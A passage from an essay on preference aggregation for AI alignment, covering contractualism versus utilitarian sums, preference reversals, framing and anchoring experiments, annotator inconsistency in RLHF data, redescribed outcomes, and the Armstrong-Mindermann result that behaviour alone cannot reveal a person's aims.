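A contractualist can answer that adding utilities is a shortcut for routine decisions, and that the parties would suspend it if it left someone with almost nothing. That answer depends on how well the system can model the parties. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that language models' simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. It also describes Jürgen Habermas's distinction between reasoning alone and arguing with the people affected, who can object. Patients in group 1 can't object to a simulated negotiation because they never see it.

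In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest centring the framework on impartial deliberation, which could reduce the advantage that bargaining gives to people with good alternatives to an agreement.

The contrast between norms and preferences can also be overstated. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) argue in *The alignment problem's problem* that Gabriel was too quick to dismiss idealised preferences, which are roughly what people would want if they were better informed and reasoned well. If everyone would endorse a norm under those conditions, they all have an idealised preference for it. Contractualists differ from utilitarians mainly in requiring that each person could accept the norm, whereas in a sum, some people's idealised preferences can outweigh others'.

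### Unjust norms

Communities can approve of terrible things. Leibo and colleagues give the example of slavery, which many people once considered appropriate, and cite research showing that necessary but unrewarding tasks fall disproportionately on women. If clinics have always kept poor patients waiting, a scheduler that learned the prevailing norms would do the same.

Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate behaviour isn't always good, and hope that communities will improve their norms by trying new ones. But people suffer under bad norms in the meantime. Two other proposals are stricter. Gabriel and Keeling require justification to the people affected, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers justify standards on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

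Even then, patients who have never had prompt care may not ask for it in a negotiation. Discussion can help if they learn what patients elsewhere receive, which is one advantage of a meeting over a form.

### Jones in the transmitter room

The idea of norms that nobody could reasonably reject comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him now, the station must interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If it waits an hour until the match ends, millions of people can watch without interruption.

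With enough viewers, adding up utilities favours leaving Jones where he is. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, and no single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's, so he would rescue Jones immediately. Most people agree with Scanlon here, so the case is usually used as an argument for contractualism.

Numbers are harder to ignore in other cases. If a rescuer can save either one person or five, all six have equally strong objections to being left to die. Scanlon replies that the additional people could reasonably reject a rule that gave their presence no weight. But suppose the choice is between saving one life and preventing a thousand people from each losing a leg. The person who would die has the strongest objection, yet many people would choose to prevent the thousand injuries. Scanlon suggests that harms might count together if they are nearly as serious as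 the largest one, but someone would still have to decide which harms are serious enough.

Comparing individual claims one at a time causes more trouble when decisions repeat, because it can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that each week a clinic can see one of its 1,000 patients an hour sooner by making the other 999 wait three minutes longer. The hour is always the largest individual claim, so comparing claims this way favours doing it every week. If each patient has one turn, then after 1,000 weeks everyone has gained one hour and lost about fifty, so they would all have rejected the rule at the start.

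A contractualist can avoid this result by asking what people would accept in advance, across all the occasions when the rule applies, but that changes the verdict about Jones. Suppose his hour of shocks is as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football 100,000 times, and that ten million viewers all had the same chance of being in his place. In advance, each would rather run the tiny risk of being trapped than miss part of the match for certain. They would therefore agree to leave him there, which is the same answer the utilitarian sum gives.

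The agreement between the two methods depends on everyone facing the same risk. Group 1 already knows that plan A will leave it with the single minute, so its members could reject the plan in advance as well as afterwards, no matter how many patients in the other groups would benefit.

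## Whether people have stable preferences beneath their circumstances

A utilitarian can grant that the clinic's forms are misleading and still want to add up the answers. She thinks the patient has a view about waiting that the pre-ticked box has distorted, and that the clinic should correct for the distortion before adding. But some patients may have had no view until they filled in the form, and then made one up from cues in the form. They would give a different answer on a better form, but there would be no earlier view to compare it with. If that is common, there may be no stable preferences to add up.

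### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people could prefer one bet when choosing between two and the other when pricing them. In a pair of bets from a later experiment, the safe bet wins $4 with a probability of 35/36 and otherwise loses $1, while the long shot wins $16 with a probability of 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they chose the safe bet. A single utility function can't produce both answers, because the bet a person prefers should be worth more money to her.

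Economists suspected that the participants were careless or had too little at stake. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments that David Grether and Charles Plott "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid people according to their answers and controlled for other explanations, but the reversals remained. With real money at stake, people who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot about 70% of the time. People who chose the long shot made the opposite reversal only about 13% of the time, a difference that careless mistakes alone would not usually produce.

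A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. If so, a person's answers depend on how she is asked, but she may still have a preference that one of the two methods measures correctly. For example, she might prefer the safe bet but be bad at pricing long shots.

### The same facts in different words

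In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they said the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect was about half as large as the original but clearly real.

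The original figures imply that at least half of the participants would have answered differently under the other wording. Up to half could have had a firm view, with 22% choosing certainty under both wordings and 28% gambling under both. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment cannot show which participants would have switched, or what they would have chosen after seeing both.

Kahneman informally tried showing people both versions of a question, and described the results in emails that Sugden (2024) prints in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. In one pair of questions, a theatregoer arrives to find that she has lost either her ticket or its price in cash. People are less willing to buy a ticket after losing a ticket than after losing cash. Those who answered the lost-ticket question first often changed from not buying to buying when they answered the second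 question, while those who answered the lost-cash question first stuck with buying. Kahneman inferred that people trusted the answer they gave when they thought about money in general.

On the disease question, by contrast, people who discovered they had given conflicting answers were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed to express their real view. Kahneman concluded that a person may have a true preference about one question and none about another. The economist Sugden doubts that people identify a true self as consistently as Kahneman supposed, and thinks the disagreement is largely empirical.

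Defaults raise the same issue. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a state where they had to decide whether to be organ donors. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. The 79% suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the default of not donating hid this. A developer who saw only the results with defaults might have concluded that people had no real opinion about donation.

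### Prices from a social security number

The strongest evidence that people make up their valuations concerns amounts of money. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

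The researchers then tested an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no shop price. They played it to 132 people and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, while those asked about 10 cents wanted 40. The difference persisted through nine rounds of pricing with real noise and real payments. Both groups, though, asked for more money for longer noises, and in the same proportions.

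These results matter for a utilitarian sum because the sum depends on how strong people's preferences are. If every patient's form included the same arbitrary price for an hour of waiting, it might raise everyone's valuations by the same proportion and leave the best plan unchanged. But suppose group 1's form included a higher price than the others', and this raised the group's valuations by half, about the same gap as in the noise experiment. Raising the value of group 1's minutes by a fifth was already enough to make plan C beat plan A, so the arbitrary price would make the scheduler switch plans.

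Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure is open to the same influence even though it uses gambles. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment by Eric Johnson and David Schkade in which an arbitrary number changed how much money people considered as good as a lottery. The utility of 0.7 that a patient gave to saving 51 minutes might therefore depend on which probability the interviewer mentioned first.

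A voting rule that uses only rankings doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the question people are asked can also change which option they prefer. In a larger version of the noise experiment, participants also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus, and their social security numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one study, Ariely offered to read poetry to his students. He first asked some whether they would pay to attend and others whether they would attend if he paid them. When he then announced that the reading was free, about a third of the first group wanted to come, but fewer than a tenth of the second did.

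Other researchers have disputed how strong these effects are. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, tested anchoring again and urged caution about striking early findings. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), who write the blog Data Colada, had already replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. A later meta-analysis of 53 studies, which Maniadis co-wrote, found a moderate effect on the prices people stated, smaller than in the early studies. Paying participants made no discernible difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds and found a larger effect, estimating that an arbitrary number shifts answers by about 0.8 standard deviations. Arbitrary numbers therefore still affect the prices people state, but less than the keyboard experiment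 implies.

### Preferences that people discover

Charles Plott came to think that many anomalies were beginners' mistakes. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reveal them. He had earlier conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that rational choice theory can fail direct tests, and that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

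Preference reversals fade in some markets. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people trade bets in an auction. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth, people's bids generally agreed with their choices. People may be learning about themselves, but they may also be learning how an auction works. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) distinguishes these two kinds of learning and discusses whether anomalies are errors in how people state their preferences, which would leave the standard theory intact.

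The economist John List found similar evidence outside the laboratory. At a sports-card show, he gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to exchange it for the other. If people kept the item they liked better, about half should have traded. Only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with about 45% of professional dealers. People who dislike giving things up may be less likely to become dealers, so List also followed some visitors over time. Those who traded more in the meantime became more willing to exchange.

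People can be consistent about unfamiliar choices too. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller asked 176 participants to divide money between themselves and someone else, and varied how much it cost to give. The choices of about nine in ten fitted some utility function that included the other person's payment. This supports the view that utility functions can describe people's choices, although Ariely and colleagues warn that consistent choices need not come from preferences that already existed. Someone can remember her first answer and make later ones agree with it.

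Kahneman objected that Plott used economics to explain rational choices and psychology only to explain mistakes. He compared this to studying optical illusions while assuming that accurate vision needs no explanation. In fog, people overestimate distances because they use blur as a cue, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. On this view, a patient who reports a steady preference is also responding to cues that happen not to have changed.

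Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, devised a test that separates discovering a preference from acquiring one in the market. He paid 200 students to drink small amounts of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a sports drink. After a free sample, they named the payment they would need to drink more, in six rounds of an auction among five or seven people. The rival to Plott's idea is the "shaping" hypothesis, according to which people with vague preferences move towards the last price they saw:

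$$b_{i,t} = b_{i,t-1} + \theta\,(p_{t-1} - b_{i,t-1}),$$

where $b_{i,t}$ is person *i*'s bid in round *t*, $p_{t-1}$ is the previous price, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how far she moves. If θ is 0.3, a student who starts at £1 will ask for £0.85 after seeing a price of £0.50, or £1.30 after seeing a price of £2.

Because Tufano put students into the 32 markets at random, tastes should have been about the same in each. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, close to the 16% expected by chance. By the sixth round the share had risen to 57%, as bids became more alike within each market and less alike between markets. If practice had revealed pre-existing tastes, the share should have stayed near its first-round level. A researcher watching a single market would have seen the bids settle and might have thought the students had discovered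 what they wanted.

Sugden and his colleagues also found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience. Even people who do have settled preferences may not discover them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, point out that trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people may stop exploring too early, especially if they are poor or impatient. Their choices then become stable without matching their true preferences. In *Preference discovery* (2025), an experiment that assigned people a utility function over fictitious goods, participants learned most but not all of their assigned preferences. A patient who has never had a prompt appointment might state the same preference every year and still be wrong about what she would like.

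### Forty million choices about self-driving cars

The best-known AI dataset of moral choices shows how much people's answers can depend on the options they are given. The Moral Machine website asked visitors whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions, each between two outcomes. Users strongly favoured saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high social status.

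Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that forcing people to choose between two groups had created some of these inequalities. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those without the third option would save the women, while 97.9% of those with it chose equal treatment.

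These answers are consistent. A person who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third will give both answers, and her preferences may be stable. But a reward model fitted to the forced choices would score saving women about 2.0 higher than saving men, and a car trained on it would take gender into account, which almost nobody wanted. The error comes from leaving out the option of equal treatment, so collecting more forced choices would not correct it.

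In a reply to the article, Awad and colleagues objected that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The new wording may not explain the whole drop, since the second study also recruited from a different online panel. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. Opinion about law-breaking was less settled, with 53.1% preferring to save people who obeyed the law.

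Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each of the nine factors, with equality in the middle. The results broadly matched the forced choices for eight factors, including a strong preference for saving the young. The exception was social status, where users had tended to save high-status people in the forced choices but most often set the slider to equality. The match would be better evidence of stable preferences if each slider had not started at an estimate based on the user's earlier answers, which was itself a default. The pattern was similar among users who moved a given slider, but the noise experiment showed that people can adjust a number and still stay close to where they started.

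The two methods gave different results on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the Moral Machine's users favoured the young even when they could choose equality. The participants were different people, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answers under the other method. Awad and colleagues accept that the methods may be measuring one stable set of preferences in different ways, or bringing out different parts of preferences that aren't yet settled.

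### Asking annotators again

Early RLHF papers usually reported how often different annotators agreed. OpenAI put the figure at about 73% in 2022. Researchers can't tell from this figure whether annotators want different things or don't know what they want, unless they also ask the same person again.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 59% when they had originally found one reply only slightly better, and it works out at 74% for the remaining comparisons.

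A repeat rate of 68% has at least two explanations. Each annotator might have a real preference and report it correctly 80% of the time, since

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

Or annotators might have firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and choose at random, with equal odds, in the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. Asking twice cannot distinguish these explanations. If researchers asked ten times, annotators would give ten identical answers in 11% of comparisons under the first explanation and 36% under the second. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a design of this kind, with ten sessions over two weeks in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney.

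*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger kidney study. It analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each, six of which appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Their answers were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less so when the considerations conflicted.

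We would expect that pattern from people with real preferences who slip more often on close calls. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Random slips would not cause this, because answers a week apart would be no less alike than answers a day apart. Some participants had come to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They might have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of the task, but their choices alone don't show which. Developers should use the later answers if they assume participants were reflecting, and the earlier ones if they assume participants were tired.

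Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before debating how to combine them. They searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had scored nearly identical material twice. In PRISM, which records people's ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, although some of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. When two harmful prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of people's ratings stayed within 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request worded differently.

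Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The proportions cover only cases where scores had changed, so they don't imply that most annotations reflect no preference. The classification also relies on judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to care. PRISM participants often score several chatbots' replies side by side, so a person could have scored the same greeting differently depending on the replies it appeared with.

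Random answers from annotators without preferences would mostly cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem is worse, because in PluriHarms the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent people therefore also removes many who give lower ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

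They also point out that a repeat test would not detect annotators who apply different standards from one another, like the nurses and physicians in Li's hospital example. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative would pass, and so would one who always takes it to mean comforting.

### A test that could tell the difference

People's answers can change with their circumstances even if they have a settled preference underneath. To test for one, researchers would have to give people different starting conditions, help them become better informed, and compare their final answers. For example, the clinic could ask half of each group whether skipping an hour's wait is worth $5, and the other half whether it is worth $50. Every patient would then try both long and short waits, see both versions of the question, and state a value several times over a few months. Patients should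 answer privately, because the students in the vinegar markets copied one another's prices.

| What lies beneath the answers | The same patient over time | The $5 and $50 halves |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference and random slips | Varies around a fixed value | Match from the start |
| A settled preference that the form distorts | Settles after experience | Start apart, then meet |
| A preference that the first question created | Settles quickly | Stay apart |
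| No preference | Keeps changing | Follow whichever number came last |

The fading reversals in Cox and Grether's auction fit the second row, and the noise experiment fits the third. Keswani and colleagues repeated their questions but did not start people under different conditions, so their study cannot distinguish between all four rows. The result could also vary by question. For example, patients might agree almost immediately that they want their insulin on time, but never settle on what an hour in a waiting room is worth.

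Researchers would have to avoid coaching people towards one answer, since the two halves' answers would also converge if the clinic taught everyone to say $20. They would also have to decide how much experience is enough. But the answers would not have to match exactly for the scheduler to choose a plan. If everyone else's minutes are worth one unit, plan C overtakes plan A once group 1's minutes are worth about 1.18. If, after months of experience, the $5 half of group 1 still valued its time below that level and the $50 half valued it above, the choice between the plans would depend on which form the clinic sent.

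## Whether circumstances can be written into the utility function

Defenders of adding utilities answer most of the critics' cases by saying that any circumstances that matter can be included in the utility function. To describe the dinner guest who leaves the last apple, the function only has to treat "an apple" and "the last apple" as different things. If a form misled a patient, they say, someone can correct her answer and the clinic can then add up the utilities.

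### Turning one option into two

If the dinner guest has a utility of 2 for taking an apple when others remain, 0 for going without, and −1 for taking the last one, she maximises utility both when she takes an apple from a full basket and when she leaves a lone apple where it is. The planner in Diamond's kidney case also included the circumstances in the outcome, by treating "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" as a separate outcome.

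Writing circumstances into the options also accounts for the woman who would accept an invitation to tea but goes home when her host offers tea or cocaine. "Tea when tea is the only offer" becomes one option and "tea when cocaine is on offer" another. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this makes her consistent only trivially. The usual test of consistency checks whether someone who picks an option from a menu still picks it when other options are removed. After the redescription, removing cocaine from the menu also changes the tea option, so the test no longer applies.

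Taken to its limit, the method can rationalise anything. For any person and any menu *A*, define

$$U(x, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if she picks } x \text{ from } A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If every combination of an appointment time and a menu had its own utility, a patient who booked by rolling dice would maximise her utility function perfectly. Ten appointment times give 1,013 menus of two or more times, and 5,110 combinations of a time and a menu. The scheduler could not use her choice from one menu to predict her choice from the next. Milder versions of the method also need much more evidence, since recording five yes-or-no circumstances turns every appointment time into 32 options.

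### Broome's limit

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. These preferences are circular, but Maurice explains that staying home would make him look like a coward if he had been offered mountaineering, and not if he had been offered Rome. If we count these two ways of staying home as different options, the circle becomes a ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

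Broome proposed a limit on such splitting, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considered a variant that allows any split but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes if there is no good reason to prefer one to the other.

The limit handles many of the earlier cases well. Taking the last apple leaves another guest without one, which is a good reason to treat it differently from taking one of several. Nobody has a good reason to care whether "morning" was already ticked on the form, so a morning appointment is the same outcome either way. A patient who keeps whichever time is preselected therefore counts as inconsistent, and the clinic knows to ask her again.

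However, we can't tell whether people are maximising utility until someone decides which differences between outcomes give them good reasons for a preference. Broome used this point against followers of David Hume, who hold that preferences can be criticised as irrational only when they are inconsistent with one another. A utilitarian who promises to take people's wishes as she finds them faces the same problem. If she sets no limit on which differences count, every pattern of choice is consistent. If she counts only those that give good reasons, as Broome does, she is already judging people's wishes.

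The philosopher James Dreier objected that a good reason might fit someone's choice without being why she made it. The dinner guest may have left the last apple because she didn't see it. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about turning down mountaineering. Baccelli and Mongin also think the best available rule is to treat two outcomes as different when the person really prefers one to the other, but they warn that such preferences can be hard to establish. People may not understand the distinctions a theorist draws, or may understand them and not care.

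Mamou invents a second traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice. She dislikes being in Rome when she could have stayed home, because she gets homesick, but she doesn't mind looking like a coward. To make sense of her choices, we have to split "Rome" into two outcomes and keep "home" as one. An assistant would need to know which outcome to split for each traveller in order to help them, but it couldn't tell from their choices alone. It could reassure Maurice by never mentioning mountains, but that wouldn't help Mauricette. The critics' point about reasons therefore also applies to the repaired utility function.

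### Adding regret, embarrassment and manners

Feelings are another thing to put into an outcome. In Allais's problem, someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing will probably regret it, whereas someone who loses a gamble that was always likely to fail will mind less. Set the utility of nothing at 0, of one million at 1 and of five million at 1.2. The usual pair of choices then maximises expected utility if "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is worth less than −1:

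$$0.11 \times 1 > 0.10 \times 1.2 + 0.01 \times u(\text{nothing, with regret}).$$

So the regret would have to be at least as bad as a million dollars is good, which some people may find believable.

Baccelli and Mongin object that such accounts add regret only where it helps them. Someone who takes the certain million should also feel regret if she learns that the lottery would have paid five million. They develop the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, and conclude that it can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still rather keep the simple expected-utility rule and look for suitable constraints on the utility function, though he allows that revising the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

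Finer outcomes also create a problem for measuring utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure requires people to compare gambles over any outcomes. One such gamble would have "staying home after an offer of mountaineering" as a prize even though nobody had offered Maurice mountaineering. He can try to imagine how he would feel about this gamble, but he can never choose it, so no system could learn its utility from his behaviour.

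Including manners in utilities can also distort their sum. Suppose one apple is left, which Ann would enjoy by 3 and Bob by 2. A planner who adds these up gives it to Ann. But Ann thinks it rude to take the last apple, and her choices imply that doing so lowers her utility by 4. Once this is included, the total is −1 if Ann gets the apple and 2 if Bob does. If the 4 measures how embarrassed she would feel, it is part of her welfare and belongs in the sum. But if it expresses her view that Bob should have a chance, his interest is counted twice, once through his own utility and once through hers. Ann leaves the apple in either case, so her choice does not show whether the 4 belongs in the sum.

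### Preferences that a utilitarian might leave out

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to avoid this double counting in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for herself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. In one of his examples, racists want scarce medicine to go to a white man rather than a black man who needs it more. Suppose the medicine is worth 10 to the black patient and 6 to the white patient, and fifty racists would each gain 0.1 from seeing the white patient receive it. The racists' preferences add 5, so total utility is 11 if the white patient gets the medicine and 10 if the black patient does. If the planner excludes external preferences, the totals are 6 and 10, and the black patient gets the medicine.

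Dworkin also objected to well-meaning external preferences. If people who never swim vote for a swimming pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' interests count more than once. In the clinic, his rule would exclude a group 2 patient's view that plan B is fairer, even if she would give up fifty minutes for it. Splitting outcomes more finely was meant to let the sum reflect people's norms, but Dworkin's rule would remove many of them. A defender of addition who wants both to split outcomes and to apply Dworkin's rule must decide, for each norm, whether it concerns the person's own life.

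Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences are often impossible to separate. Someone may feel uncomfortable in a waiting room because she is prejudiced against others there, but the discomfort is still hers. He didn't expect any vote or survey to separate the two, and argued that people need rights partly to protect them from decisions that external preferences would otherwise settle.

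Harsanyi also excluded some preferences. In a 1977 essay he distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. He counted only true preferences, and left out those that came from antisocial motives such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This gives utilitarians an answer to Tasioulas's question about feeding Christians to lions, since the spectators' pleasure would not count, however many there were.

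Harsanyi excluded spiteful preferences because he thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another. That principle is attractive, but it is a moral judgement about preferences and does not come from adding them up. It also conflicts with the main premise of his theorem, that a planner should not overrule a preference everybody shares. Suppose Ann and Bob hate each other. They can each have 5 units of comfort, or each have 4 and gain 2 more from enjoying the other's loss. Both prefer the second option, by 6 to 5, but a planner who ignores spite chooses the first. Harsanyi could restate the premise to cover only preferences without spite, but it was appealing because it stopped the planner from overruling everybody, and the restated version would allow that in cases like this one.

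### The rational agent inside

Correcting mistakes seems less controversial than excluding malice. If a patient booked an afternoon appointment because she never scrolled down to the mornings, we can ask what she would have chosen had she seen them. In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised what they called "preference purification", which extends this approach to every influence that standard theory treats as an error. It treats each person as an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that interferes with the agent's decisions. An economist who could remove the shell would find the preferences to satisfy. But psychologists have not discovered such an agent, and Infante and colleagues argued that economists had assumed it existed without explaining how it would think.

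A patient may be drawn to mornings when the form lists them first and to afternoons when it lists those first. She may have both inclinations even if she knows everything about the two options and makes no error of logic, so more information and more careful reasoning need not remove either one. An economist who calls one of them an error has assumed rather than shown that a rational person's wishes wouldn't depend on the order of a list.

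This objection doesn't affect every correction. We can know that a tourist who looks the wrong way before crossing a British road wants to reach the other side alive without a theory of her inner self. People also sometimes converge on one answer after practice, as Cox and Grether's bidders did. The objection is serious where different starting points lead to different settled answers, as with the noise and the vinegar, because in those cases there may be no true preferences to add up.

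Even if true preferences exist, an AI system may have no access to them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe two possible ways to learn them. Developers could build a learning method that accounts for every bias in people's feedback, or they could put people in a state where their feedback is unbiased. Nobody knows how to do the first for people in general. For the second, philosophers have described ideal observers who are calm, impartial and fully informed, and Roderick Firth even required them to be omniscient.

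### The chess player's aims and errors

A chess player can make a losing move without wanting to lose. Russell uses this example to argue that a machine must take into account how people actually think, so that it can separate their aims from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot work out how people think from their behaviour alone, however much of it is observed.

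They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which records what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and looks for a pair such that

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose the observer already knows exactly what the chess player will do in every position. Many pairs still fit, including these:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper would conclude |
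|---|---|---|
| The moves she makes, each worth 1, and all others worth 0 | Picks the move worth most | She is already playing as she wishes |
| Those same moves worth −1, and all others worth 0 | Picks the move worth least | She should make almost any other move |
| Nothing; every move is worth 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing would help or harm her |
| To win | Looks a few moves ahead and misses things | She would welcome a better move |

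The first three pairs are the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations. All four pairs predict every move equally well, so watching more games can't show which is correct. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. An anti-rational player who wanted to lose would say she wanted to win.

Scientists usually deal with rival explanations of the same data by choosing the simplest, but that fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the whole of the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The habit explanation consists of little more than this description, plus a reward of zero. Writing *K* for complexity, they show that

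$$K(\text{habit}, 0) \le K(p,R) + c$$

for every pair that fits, where *c* is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. The rational and anti-rational explanations in the table are nearly as short for the same reason. The explanation we would accept is probably longer, since it must also say how far ahead she looks, what distracts her and which of her moves were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step without proving it.

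Suppose a program gives a sensible explanation of a player's moves by describing what she wants and how she chooses. Reversing both leaves her moves unchanged and lengthens the program by only two minus signs, so preferring simpler explanations can't tell us whether she wants something or its exact opposite. Whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

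One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. People have limited memory, time and attention, and researchers can model a person as making good use of them. A chess player who looks three moves ahead will avoid a checkmate in one but walk into a checkmate in five. If we assume that people generally try to get what they want, then wanting to win with limited foresight explains both results, while wanting to lose does not. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this reply in which biases are efficient in the environment where humans evolved. They answer that this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it would treat evolution's goals as ours.

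People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they still hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to identify a person's aims and mistakes.

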